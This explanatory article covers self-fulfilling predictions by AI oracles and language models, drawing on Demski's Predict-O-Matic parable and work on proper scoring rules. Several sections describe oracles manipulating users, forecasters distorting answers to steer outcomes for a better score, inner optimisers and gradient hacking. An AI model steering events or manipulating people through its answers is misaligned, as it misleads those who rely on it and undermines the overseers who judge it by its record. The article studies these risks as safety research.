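# Self-fulfilling predictions by language models used as oracles

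## What is an oracle, and how can a prediction make itself come true?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended way of affecting the world is by answering questions. A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes true, or more likely to be true, because somebody made it. People act on the answers of an oracle they trust, and their actions sometimes make those answers accurate. Developers who reward an oracle only for accuracy may therefore also be rewarding it for making self-fulfilling predictions. This issue now matters in practice because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained purely to predict text, and a great many people now ask them questions.

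Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle as a safety proposal. They were concerned that a machine far more intelligent than people could direct the future according to goals its designers had got wrong, and solving this problem in general had turned out harder than expected. An oracle looked like a smaller problem because it gives an answer and leaves people to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent with a flawed goal can do harm by sending messages, moving money or running code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, argue similarly that a system that forecasts without autonomously pursuing goals could be safer and still useful for many purposes.

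The person who reads the answer is therefore the main safeguard, and also the weak spot, because their decision depends on the answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even this narrow design raised considerable difficulties. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, went further and expected most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers, in order to gain more control over the world. Self-fulfilling prediction is a more modest danger in one respect, since it requires only a reward for being right and no interest in control.

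### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

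Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the bank run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. The withdrawal gives a second depositor reason to believe the same, and the two withdrawals together persuade a third, and so on until the bank fails. Biggs counts this as a self-fulfilling prophecy partly because the bank would have survived had the depositors believed otherwise, and partly because they mistakenly take its failure as proof that it was unsound all along. Merton made the same point about the prophet, who will cite the course of events as evidence of having been right. This makes it hard to judge an oracle by its record, because a run of correct answers looks the same whether the oracle foresaw the outcomes or helped to cause them.

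Merton required a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false at the outset. Biggs loosens this to "false or arbitrary", since it is sometimes hard to say what the truth was before anyone formed a belief. Biggs's definition suits oracles better, because a forecast of 60 percent is rarely simply true or false.

Some predictions make themselves false. Merton called these "suicidal" prophecies, though they are now usually called self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up.

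### Response functions and fixed points

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from effects of this kind that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. Some notation helps show the error in his argument. If a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, the event's true probability once p is public is f(p), where f is called the response function. For Halley's comet, f is constant because the announcement doesn't affect the comet. A fixed point is a prediction that is still correct after it is announced, so f(p) = p.

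Suppose a bank has a 20 percent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and suppose that a published forecast pulls the true probability halfway towards itself. This is a case of the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), and it gives

f(p) = 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5p + 0.1.

A forecast of 60 percent raises the chance of failure to 40 percent, so it partly fulfills itself but is still wrong. A forecast of 20 percent leaves the chance at 20 percent and is the only forecast that is correct once public. If forecasts fully fulfilled themselves, f(p), the chance of failure after a forecast of p, would equal p for every p, and the forecaster could announce any number and be right.

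Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, answered Morgenstern in 1954. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response function is continuous and the predicted quantity stays within bounds. For a single probability, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof by drawing f across a square from the left edge to the right. If the pencil never lifts or leaves the square, the line must touch the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome.

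Forecasts can also be self-defeating. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* describes an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so extreme forecasts push the favourite's chance of winning back towards 50 percent. Suppose a candidate has an 80 percent chance of winning if the forecaster stays silent. Under the paper's formula, announcing 80 percent lowers that chance to about 69 percent, and announcing a certain win lowers it to 50 percent. Announcing 73.4 percent makes the chance 73.4 percent, so an accurate public forecast is possible, but it differs from the forecast that would be accurate if kept private.

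Even when a correct public prediction exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and so may never discover the correct announcement. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. More recently, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, within any chosen groups of cases, by publishing predictions and observing the results. This holds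 even if the response function has jumps, as long as the predictor can randomise.

Perdomo also showed that such predictions can be poor ones, matching the outcomes they help to produce while explaining none of the variation in them. There may also be more than one correct prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The function relating the forecast to the true chance of a run has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. If the newspaper announces 50 percent, the true chance is 47.6 percent, and if it announces 70, the true chance is 71.8. A forecaster who kept revising the announcement to match the latest true chance would therefore move from 50 down towards 10, or from 70 up towards 90. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would both be accurate, but the bank's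 depositors have good reason to care which one the newspaper prints.

### Language models as predictors

A GPT-style model predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. During training, the model works through an enormous collection of existing writing. At each position, the training program computes a penalty called the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, the log loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading probability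 forecasts, with its sign reversed. This is why mathematics about human forecasters is relevant to language models.

A program produces text by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt, and this turns a text predictor into an oracle. Text with a question followed by the word "Answer" usually continues with an answer, so a good text predictor will tend to supply one.

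A user who wants a forecast can have the model write out a percentage, or can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of the token "yes". The two numbers may differ, and neither is strictly what was scored in training, where the log loss is applied to predictions about documents. Using a prediction about text as a forecast of events is only as reliable as the connection between the texts and the world. Training also takes the right next token from an existing corpus, whereas in ordinary use no right token exists yet and nobody computes a penalty.

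Much of the later argument depends on whether training is offline or online. In offline training, such as training on an archive of web pages, people collect the data in advance, so the model's outputs during training cannot change them. In online training, the data arrive after the model's outputs and may depend on them. For example, a video service trains online if it keeps updating its recommender on what viewers watched after seeing the recommendations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a video the model predicts people will like gets a prominent place, so more people watch it. They distinguish two ways for a predictor to reduce its errors, which they call learning (fitting the data as they are) and steering (shifting the data towards something easier to predict). While a corpus stays fixed, only learning can lower the loss.

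Actual language models are trained only partly offline. After the offline stage, developers commonly train the model further using grades for its own sampled answers, and a corpus collected next year will include text that this year's models wrote.

### Three meanings of "incentive"

People who ask whether a text predictor has an "incentive" to make self-fulfilling predictions may be asking about any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

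A scoring rule may reward influence, meaning that some answers earn a better expected score because of how they change the outcome. Whether it does can be calculated from the scoring rule and the response function, even for an oracle that nobody has built. In the newspaper example, an accurate forecast of 60 percent has an expected log loss of about 0.67, while accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent each have an expected loss of about 0.33. The expected score is therefore better in either of the more predictable situations than in the uncertain one, and it is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

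Whether training selects for using that influence is a separate question, because training responds only to the penalties it actually computes. If no answer given during training ever altered an outcome, a disposition to exploit the influence would not have improved the model's score, even if the scoring rule would reward it in principle. Where answers do alter outcomes, training can select for using the influence even if nothing inside the model represents it. For example, a video recommender may come to favour videos that people watch because it recommended them, since the weights that had that effect scored better.

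Finally, the finished model may aim to make its own predictions come true. It would have to compare possible answers by how accurate each would be once people had read it, and choose on that basis. Whether a particular model does this depends on the computation inside it. Selection for influence makes such an aim more plausible but doesn't establish it, and a model could learn to choose answers this way for some other reason even without that selection.

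A commenter on the forum LessWrong described this problem almost in full in 2012, six years before the first GPT model. The comment appeared under *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a post criticising an organisation that worked on the risks of AI. The commenter argued that an oracle tends to give whatever answer its model of the world rates most likely to be correct, and that a powerful enough oracle can also model the effects of giving each answer. Such an oracle would therefore produce strongly self-fulfilling prophecies with no regard for human values.

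In reply to the third claim, one participant objected that the argument requires a special architecture that scores each candidate answer by the results of giving it, and that engineers would more naturally build a predictor that ignores its own act of answering. Another was less sure, because a general-purpose predictor has a great deal of data about itself and might take its own answers into account by default, like any other fact about the world.

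## What does the Predict-O-Matic parable argue?

On 15 October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski posted a short story on LessWrong, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The Predict-O-Matic is a machine that answers questions about the future, and its makers want it to be as accurate as possible. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist each explain what the machine will do once people act on its answers, and they contradict one another. The story is part of Demski's sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), about systems that pursue a goal through some effects of their actions while ignoring others.

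Two days later, Demski published a commentary on the story. He did not confidently endorse any character's view, and explained that the main aim was to understand how such a machine would behave, not to design a safe oracle. The characters' arguments depend on different assumptions about how the machine works, so they can't all apply to the same machine.

### Choosing among fixed points

The intern begins with the machine's influence on stocks, which rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall (quoted in Sempere, 2020, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*). The response function could then have several fixed points, which are predictions that would come true if made, and the intern argues that something must determine which one the machine predicts.

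That choice could decide an election. In his work on election forecasts, which Sempere also quotes, Herbert Simon found that a pollster can always publish at least one prediction that comes true and leaves the winner unchanged. There may also be predictions that would come true but cause the candidate who would otherwise have won to lose. A pollster who cared only about being right would have no reason to avoid them.

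As in the newspaper example, predictable outcomes earn better scores, so the machine might favour answers that make the world more predictable. The story's extreme case is George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which it describes as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

For this to happen, something in the machine has to compare fixed points and pick one. In his commentary, Demski names an algorithm that does this, logical induction. It assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before it has worked out whether they are true. It finds a fixed point by exhaustive search, which takes an enormous amount of computation but lets a designer select the fixed point that is best by some criterion other than accuracy. Ordinary learning algorithms have no such step, and typically don't guarantee that the machine reaches a fixed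 point. The intern's claim that the machine "must choose" therefore applies to an unusual design.

The engineer doubts that the machine would evaluate its answers the way the intern imagines. The machine has an internal model that assigns probabilities to events, and it answers a question with what the model predicts people will observe. The engineer therefore treats the probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, as the probability of an event given that same event, "which just has to be one". Every candidate answer then gets the maximum score, so the machine can't use this measure to choose between them.

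This is right as a statement about conditional probability, and Demski later confirmed that the engineer meant "given" in that sense. But it leaves out the effect of the announcement. In the newspaper example, the probability of a bank run given that a run happens is 100 percent, while the probability of a run given that the newspaper announces a 50 percent chance is 47.6 percent. The engineer is describing a machine that never computes the second probability, so it wouldn't search for self-fulfilling predictions, although it could still make them by accident.

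One reader took the engineer's remark in nearly the opposite way, to mean that the machine should check whether its prediction would still hold after people heard it, adjust the prediction, and check again until it settled near a fixed point. The reader expected completely self-fulfilling predictions to be rare under this procedure, but predictions that slightly raised their own chances of coming true to be fairly common. An earlier response to the parable, John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), argued that a plain predictor would not include such a check unless somebody added it.

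### Learning from what happened

The mathematician considers the learning rule, which adjusts the machine after each outcome so that its output would have been closer to what people observed. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the algorithm tries actions and strengthens those that earned more reward, so it can come to favour answers that earn reward through their effects. A rule that only moves outputs towards past observations never compares answers by their consequences.

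Demski endorses this distinction in the commentary and calls it critical. Training gives the system information about what it should have output, then updates it towards a version that would have output that. This applies to any training that supplies a right answer afterwards, including next-token prediction.

Such a rule does not ensure that the machine will arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a simple traffic predictor forecasts whatever happened the day before. It forecasts a quiet road and drivers fill it, so the next day it forecasts a busy road and drivers stay away. The forecast alternates forever and is wrong every day. Demski compares this with fashion, where publicity can make a trend last, as it did for a long time with neckties in business, or end it through overuse.

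Demski also objects to the usual picture of training as a walk downhill. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes the weights at each step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on recent data. In offline training, a small enough step improves the expected loss, but in online training the step assumes that the future will resemble the past, and the machine's own answers may make that assumption false.

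*Partial Agency*, the opening post of the sequence of the same name, explains why this kind of training does little to encourage manipulating later questions. Suppose a manipulative answer on Monday raises the machine's loss by 0.1 but makes Tuesday's question easier, lowering its loss that day by 1.0. Total loss over the two days falls by 0.9, but Monday's update responds only to the extra 0.1 and weakens the parts of the network that produced the manipulation. Tuesday's update strengthens whichever parts gave the easy answer, including parts that had nothing to do with Monday's answer. The manipulative parts therefore receive all of the weakening but only some of the strengthening, so they may shrink over time.

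Demski calls these "very rough intuitions" and allows for exceptions. The same parts of the network might happen to both manipulate on Monday and benefit on Tuesday. Training might also produce an inner optimiser, a structure inside the network that searches for ways to reach some goal. This optimiser could get all the benefit of its own manipulation, because the other parts of the network wouldn't be able to exploit it.

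A predictor can also gradually start making self-fulfilling predictions without any search. Demski gave Maxwell the example of a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and usually does it if they can see how. The machine's predictions make this person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns these regularities, especially the predictions that worked best as suggestions, which makes the behaviour more regular still. The learning rule only copies what it observes, but the machine and the person together settle on a fixed point.

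### Strategies as traders

The economist first compares the machine to a decision market, in which traders bet on what would follow from each of several options and somebody uses the prices to choose one. Later the economist decides that a prediction market is a better comparison. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a forecast. The traders represent competing strategies inside the machine, and their wealth represents how much each strategy influences the machine's answer.

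For one kind of learner the comparison is exact. A Bayesian learner starts with several hypotheses, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards those that assigned more probability to what happened. Suppose hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, the weights add up to one, and it assigns probability qᵢ to an event. The learner's overall forecast is the weighted average

p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

If the event happens, Bayes's rule changes each weight to

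new wᵢ = wᵢqᵢ / p.

We can treat wᵢ as a trader's money. The trader spends a share qᵢ of it on contracts that cost p and pay 1 if the event happens, and the rest on contracts that cost 1 − p and pay 1 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the trader ends up with wᵢqᵢ / p, which equals the new weight.

A hypothesis therefore gains weight only by giving the event a higher probability than the average did. It gains nothing by making everybody's forecasts more accurate, and the economist and the intern disagree on this point. One of the story's examples of causing disruption for profit is flooding the streets with jelly beans. Suppose that one hypothesis, with 1 percent of the weight, can bring this about and gives it a 90 percent chance, while all the others give it 1 percent. The overall forecast is 1.89 percent. If the jelly beans appear, the hypothesis's weight jumps from 1 percent to about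 48 percent. If the plan fails, its weight falls to about 0.1 percent, but it gives failure only a 10 percent chance.

This makes the machine as a whole less accurate. Its log loss on the day of the jelly beans is about 4.0, whereas its expected loss would have been about 0.06 if the strategy had left the streets alone. If the strategy had instead used its influence to keep the streets reliably clear, and every other strategy had expected this, qᵢ would have equalled p for all of them. The strategy's weight would then have stayed at 1 percent, however much the machine's accuracy improved.

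Sempere calls this problem a market for entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The story's other examples are assassination and a company head who ruins the firm while betting against it. The second risk is partly why laws restrict insider trading. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) model prediction markets inside firms and work out how much outcome manipulation to expect in equilibrium and how it affects prices.

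There are also real cases, though they are less clear. In 2003 the US Department of Defense publicised a Policy Analysis Market and speculated that it might cover terrorist attacks. Critics called it a "terrorism futures market" and the Pentagon quickly cancelled it. In 2017 an unknown pollster, Delphi Analytica, reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan by 30 percent to 26. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and finished the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald believed that somebody in a chat room of PredictIt users had produced the poll, probably more to fool the press than to make money. The poll's effect on the race is harder to establish than its effect on the price, although Kid Rock later promised to take a "hard look" at running.

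Human traders can act outside the market, but a strategy inside a predictor may be able to affect events only through the machine's answer, which blends all the strategies together. In the jelly bean example, a strategy with 1 percent of the weight would barely move the published forecast, so it might not have the influence that the example requires. Demski conceded that the story's discussion of prediction markets was "rather loose", and that the economist had brought in a new model without addressing many of the earlier points.

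One reader tried to reconcile the economist with the intern by suggesting that the machine's strategies might still rely on self-fulfilling predictions, but that the most successful ones choose fixed points their rivals fail to anticipate. Demski agreed that this was compatible with a myopic predictor, which optimises only its current answer. A strategy that tried to manipulate events by giving wrong answers would lose to more accurate ones, so a strategy could manipulate events only by choosing among correct answers. Demski also saw problems with this account and remained unsure how to think about the combined case.

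### The engineer's duality conjecture

The engineer also suggests that the machine might maximise prediction error, because of a "duality principle" by which minimising in one direction means maximising in another. When a commenter asked what this meant, Demski called it a speculative conjecture that had come up while writing the story. Demski thought of the engineer as trying to persuade the boss with "wild but impressive sounding conjectures".

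Prediction error depends on both the predictions and the events. Suppose training gives credit for lowering the error by improving predictions and ignores changes in events. Part of the network could then earn credit repeatedly by disturbing events, which raises the error, and correcting the predictions to fit, which lowers it again. Training meant to improve predictions would therefore also reward the network for changing events in ways that increase the error.

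Demski's commentary corrects an important point in the conjecture. The argument gives a reason to choose events on which the current prediction scores badly, but no reason to choose events on which every prediction would score badly. Suppose the machine gives heads a 90 percent chance. The argument then supports forcing the coin to land tails rather than making it fair. Tails would give this prediction a log loss of 2.3, while a predictor that was certain of tails would lose nothing. If the coin were fair, no predictor could do better than an expected loss of 0.69.

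Once the machine has learned to predict tails, the profitable surprise is heads, and a long series of such reversals could look to the machine much like flips of a fair coin. Demski suspected that repeated surprises would push outcomes towards maximum unpredictability in this way, and that a system that selected fixed points could reach it directly.

Such a system would have no single objective, since some of its parts would be raising the error that others were lowering. Demski describes it as learning to fight with itself. A more basic difficulty with the conjecture is that if the machine can affect the world only through its predictions, x and y both depend on the same outputs, and it isn't clear how training could act on only one of them. Demski ended the discussion by expressing little trust in any of this reasoning.

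### Evolving to extinction

In a later post in the sequence, Demski made the economist's argument more definite, starting from an analogy with evolution. A gene could make the air harder for every member of a species to breathe, but affect its carriers slightly less. Natural selection would favour the gene because carriers do better than non-carriers, possibly until the species died out. Bayes's rule likewise gives a hypothesis more weight for predicting better than its rivals, even if every forecast gets worse.

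Demski's model is a Bayesian learner with a large, fixed number of hypotheses. Besides making predictions, each hypothesis can write messages to a diagnostic log that people read, and people pay more attention to messages from the more probable hypotheses. The log gives hypotheses a separate way to influence people, which the prediction market comparison lacked. For example, a hypothesis could print stock tips, and people might act on them.

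A message that made the world more predictable would help many hypotheses, so Bayes's rule would not particularly favour the hypothesis that produced it. A hypothesis would gain a large advantage if its message led people to do something no other hypothesis predicted. Over time, hypotheses that produce such surprising outcomes come to dominate. They make events as unpredictable as possible for the learner as a whole, while at least one hypothesis must still predict what happens.

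A commenter objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is just a possible state of affairs, which cannot act or have aims. Demski replied that in a working program with a rich enough set of hypotheses, each one could be a piece of code that does various things when it runs. Saying that a hypothesis "wants" something is shorthand for saying that hypotheses with a certain tendency gain weight through selection. Another commenter thought the log was just bad engineering. Demski answered that removing it would not be enough because people also use the predictions to make decisions, although the results are "more muddy" without a separate channel.

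It is uncertain how far this applies to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps many competing hypotheses. Demski points to the lottery ticket hypothesis, under which a large network behaves like a collection of smaller candidate networks, or "tickets", and training mostly strengthens the good ones. In a simplified version, a ticket with a manipulative strategy sometimes gives a bad prediction and loses weight. It regains that weight elsewhere because its manipulation creates situations that the other tickets predict poorly.

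Demski accepted that the argument does not apply to a training set that offers no opportunity for manipulation, and considered it most directly relevant to online training. The argument might still apply to a network that learns during offline training how to keep learning once people use it, since the learning method it acquires might have the same fault.

### What the characters leave out

At the end of the story, the narrator addresses "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". The learning algorithm keeps this cluster because it produces useful predictions, but the cluster sacrifices some accuracy to manipulate people for other purposes. One reader disliked this ending because it seemed to contradict the rest of the story, where everything follows from the pursuit of accuracy. Ordinary training would tend to remove the inaccurate answers and keep the useful ones, so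 the ending assumes a cluster whose useful predictions and manipulation are hard for training to separate. Demski was hinting at gradient hacking, in which part of a network behaves in ways that control how training changes it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, noticed that the characters discuss only asymptotic performance, meaning how the machine behaves after unlimited training. They ignore inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. Two networks could give identical answers to every training question even though one only predicts and the other contains an inner optimiser with its own goal. Which one training produces would then depend on the method's inductive bias.

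Demski agreed that inner optimisers might arise this way, and said the ending partly meant that "no one got it right, because this stuff is very complicated". Inductive bias alone is hard to take into account. A Bayesian learner's bias is explicit in the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it sees any data, but a neural network's bias comes from its architecture, starting weights and learning rule together, and nobody has written it down in a comparable form.

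## Does rewarding accuracy reward self-fulfilling answers?

The characters in Demski's story argue about what a machine built for accuracy would do, but none of them specifies how its makers measure accuracy. Statisticians have worked on such measures since the 1950s. When a forecast can affect the outcome, the standard measures reward the forecaster for using that influence. Surprisingly, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not accurate.

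### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, with higher numbers for better forecasts. The obvious rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60 percent chance. Announcing 60 percent scores 0.6 if the event happens and 0.4 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.52. Announcing 100 percent scores 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.60.

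A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by announcing the probabilities they believe, and as strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower expected score.

The logarithmic rule, which is a language model's log loss with its sign reversed, is strictly proper. The quadratic rule is also strictly proper and makes the arithmetic easier. If p is the list of announced probabilities and q the list of true ones, the expected score is

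S = 2p·q − |p|².

Here p·q means multiplying each announced probability by the matching true one and adding the results, and |p|² is the sum of the squared announced probabilities. For an event that either happens or doesn't, we can write p and q for the announced and true chances that it happens. The formula then rearranges to

S = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The last term penalizes inaccuracy and is zero when p equals q. The rest depends only on how predictable the event is, ranging from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1 for a certain event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) split the Brier score the same way in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The Brier score is a rescaled version of the quadratic rule and is common in weather forecasting.

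If the response function f is constant, the forecaster can't change q or the predictability part of its score. It can improve its score only by reducing the inaccuracy penalty, so honesty is best. The proof requires q to stay fixed while p varies. Most of the literature leaves this assumption unstated, but Boeken and colleagues found it stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

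### When the forecast moves the outcome

Suppose a website publishes forecasts of whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. This campaign has a 60 percent chance, and a forecast of 60 percent leaves it there. A higher forecast attracts backers and a lower one puts them off, so that half of any change in the forecast passes into the true probability:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The only fixed point is 60 percent, but a forecast of 100 percent gets the highest expected score. Replacing q with f(p) in the quadratic score cancels the squared terms and leaves an expected score of 0.4 + 0.2p, which increases with p.

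| Forecast | True chance | Predictability part | Inaccuracy penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Raising the forecast from 60 to 100 percent lowers the forecaster's score by 0.08 for accuracy and raises it by 0.16 for predictability. The forecaster benefits from its influence even though its forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. Its score rises from 0.52 to 0.60, just as it would under the naive rule that rewards exaggeration. When half of each change in the forecast passes into the outcome, the quadratic rule gives exactly the same incentives as the naive rule.

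An honest forecast does not maximize the expected score here because forecasting gives the forecaster a stake in the event. An honest forecast of 60 percent scores 0.68 if the campaign succeeds and 0.28 if it fails, a difference of 0.40. Raising the forecast by one point raises the chance of success by half a point, which adds about 0.002 to the expected score. The inaccuracy penalty for that step is only 0.00005 because the penalty depends on the square of a small error, so a small first step away from honesty raises the expected score.

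Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explain the same effect with a betting market. A trader who has bought many contracts on a candidate at prices up to 60 cents wants that candidate to win. If buying one more contract at a slight loss makes the win more likely, it can raise the value of the trader's other contracts by more than that loss.

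The logarithmic rule reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. For the same campaign, the best forecast under that rule is about 82 percent, which produces a true chance of about 71 percent. Its expected log loss is 0.638, compared with 0.673 for the honest forecast. The best forecast stays below 100 percent because the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty when an outcome given zero probability occurs.

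A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score, counting its own effect on the outcome. For this campaign, the optimal forecast is 100 percent under the quadratic rule and 82 percent under the logarithmic rule.

The campaign is a case of the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, by Alan Chan. Chan proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike, a slightly dishonest forecast scores better than the honest one unless the event's original chance is 0, 50 or 100 percent. In Chan's calculations, the best forecasts are too high for events that are more likely than not and too low for the others.

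When forecasts are self-defeating, the distortion is in the opposite direction. In the same paper's election example, the only accurate public forecast is 73.4 percent, but the best forecast under the quadratic rule is about 68 percent, which leaves the favourite with a 76 percent chance of winning. The forecaster gives up some accuracy by understating the favourite's chance, because a more confident forecast would make the race closer and harder to predict.

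### How common and how large the errors are

These examples could be unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues examined how general the problem is for a forecaster that knows the response function and maximises its expected score.

Their Proposition 1 shows that no strictly proper rule solves this problem for every response function. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 percent, there is a response function with that single fixed point for which some other forecast scores better, even though the function only dampens the forecast's influence. The proof starts from a world where forecasts fully fulfil themselves, so every forecast is accurate. Some still score better than others, because a strictly proper rule always gives honest forecasts higher scores in some situations than in others. If the influence is then weakened very slightly, so that only the fixed point remains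 accurate, the scores change very little. A forecast that scored better than the fixed point before therefore still does, although it is now slightly wrong.

Proposition 1 shows only that bad cases exist. Theorem 2 shows that they are typical, and for two outcomes the reason fits into one equation. Let g(p) be the forecaster's stake, meaning its score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't. Let g′(p) be the rate at which the stake grows with the forecast, and f′(p) the rate at which the true chance responds to the forecast. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent, a small change in either direction can't improve it, and this requires

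p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the forecast's error, which is zero only if the right side is also zero. This requires that either the forecast has no influence at that point or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the stake vanishes only at 50 percent. If we draw a smooth response function at random, the probability that its fixed point falls exactly where either condition holds is zero.

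The theorem's definition of randomness assumes that the slope of the response function varies continuously, so it gives no weight to cases where forecasts have exactly no influence, such as forecasts of Halley's comet. For many real questions, forecasts have little or no influence on the outcome. The theorem also doesn't show how large the error is, and the error may be negligible.

The same equation limits the size of the error. The ratio g(p)/g′(p) is at most 0.5 under the quadratic rule and about 0.22 under the logarithmic rule. If no more than a tenth of any change in the forecast passes into the outcome, the best forecast is off by at most 5 percentage points under the quadratic rule and about 2 under the logarithmic rule. In the crowdfunding campaign, half of each change passes through, and the error of 11 points is almost exactly the logarithmic limit.

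But an error that is small in percentage points can be large as a ratio. Suppose a sound bank has a 1 percent chance of failing, and a change in the forecast again moves the true chance by half as much. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast that scores best is about 0.13 percent, while the true chance is about 0.57 percent. The forecast is off by less than half a percentage point, but the true risk is more than four times as high as the forecast. An insurer of the bank's deposits would care much more about the ratio.

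Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule in 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes and a linear response function, and searched each world for the performatively optimal forecast. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities, was 0.100. That is about the error produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138.

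Forecasts had a lot of influence in these worlds. The paper's figures imply an average of about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the crowdfunding campaign. A single answer from a real oracle would rarely move events that much, though Treutlein and colleagues point out that influence may add up over many answers. The simulation is therefore more useful as evidence that sizeable errors don't require a specially chosen example than as an estimate of how wrong a real oracle would be. Errors correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with influence (0.31).

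### Which accurate forecast scores best

When several forecasts would be accurate, the scoring rule also affects which one the forecaster should choose. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent, with expected quadratic scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. The two extreme forecasts tie and score higher than the middle one, as they do with the log loss. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this ranking holds for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike. Under such a rule, the accurate forecast with the lowest entropy has the best expected score.

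The tie holds only if the forecaster has to be accurate. If it can announce any forecast, the one that scores best under the quadratic rule is 100 percent, which makes the true chance of a run 94.6 percent. The expected score is then 0.892, compared with a best of about 0.844 on the side where the bank survives. The logarithmic rule gives a similar result, with a best forecast of about 97 percent and a true chance of about 94 percent.

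Neither rule favours a bank run. The response function happens to be steeper around 90 percent than around 10 percent, so exaggeration has more effect there. If the public reacted slightly differently, the same forecaster would do best by reassuring everybody. This seems more worrying than a consistent bias, because whether the bank survives depends on a detail of readers' reactions that nobody designing the oracle would think to check.

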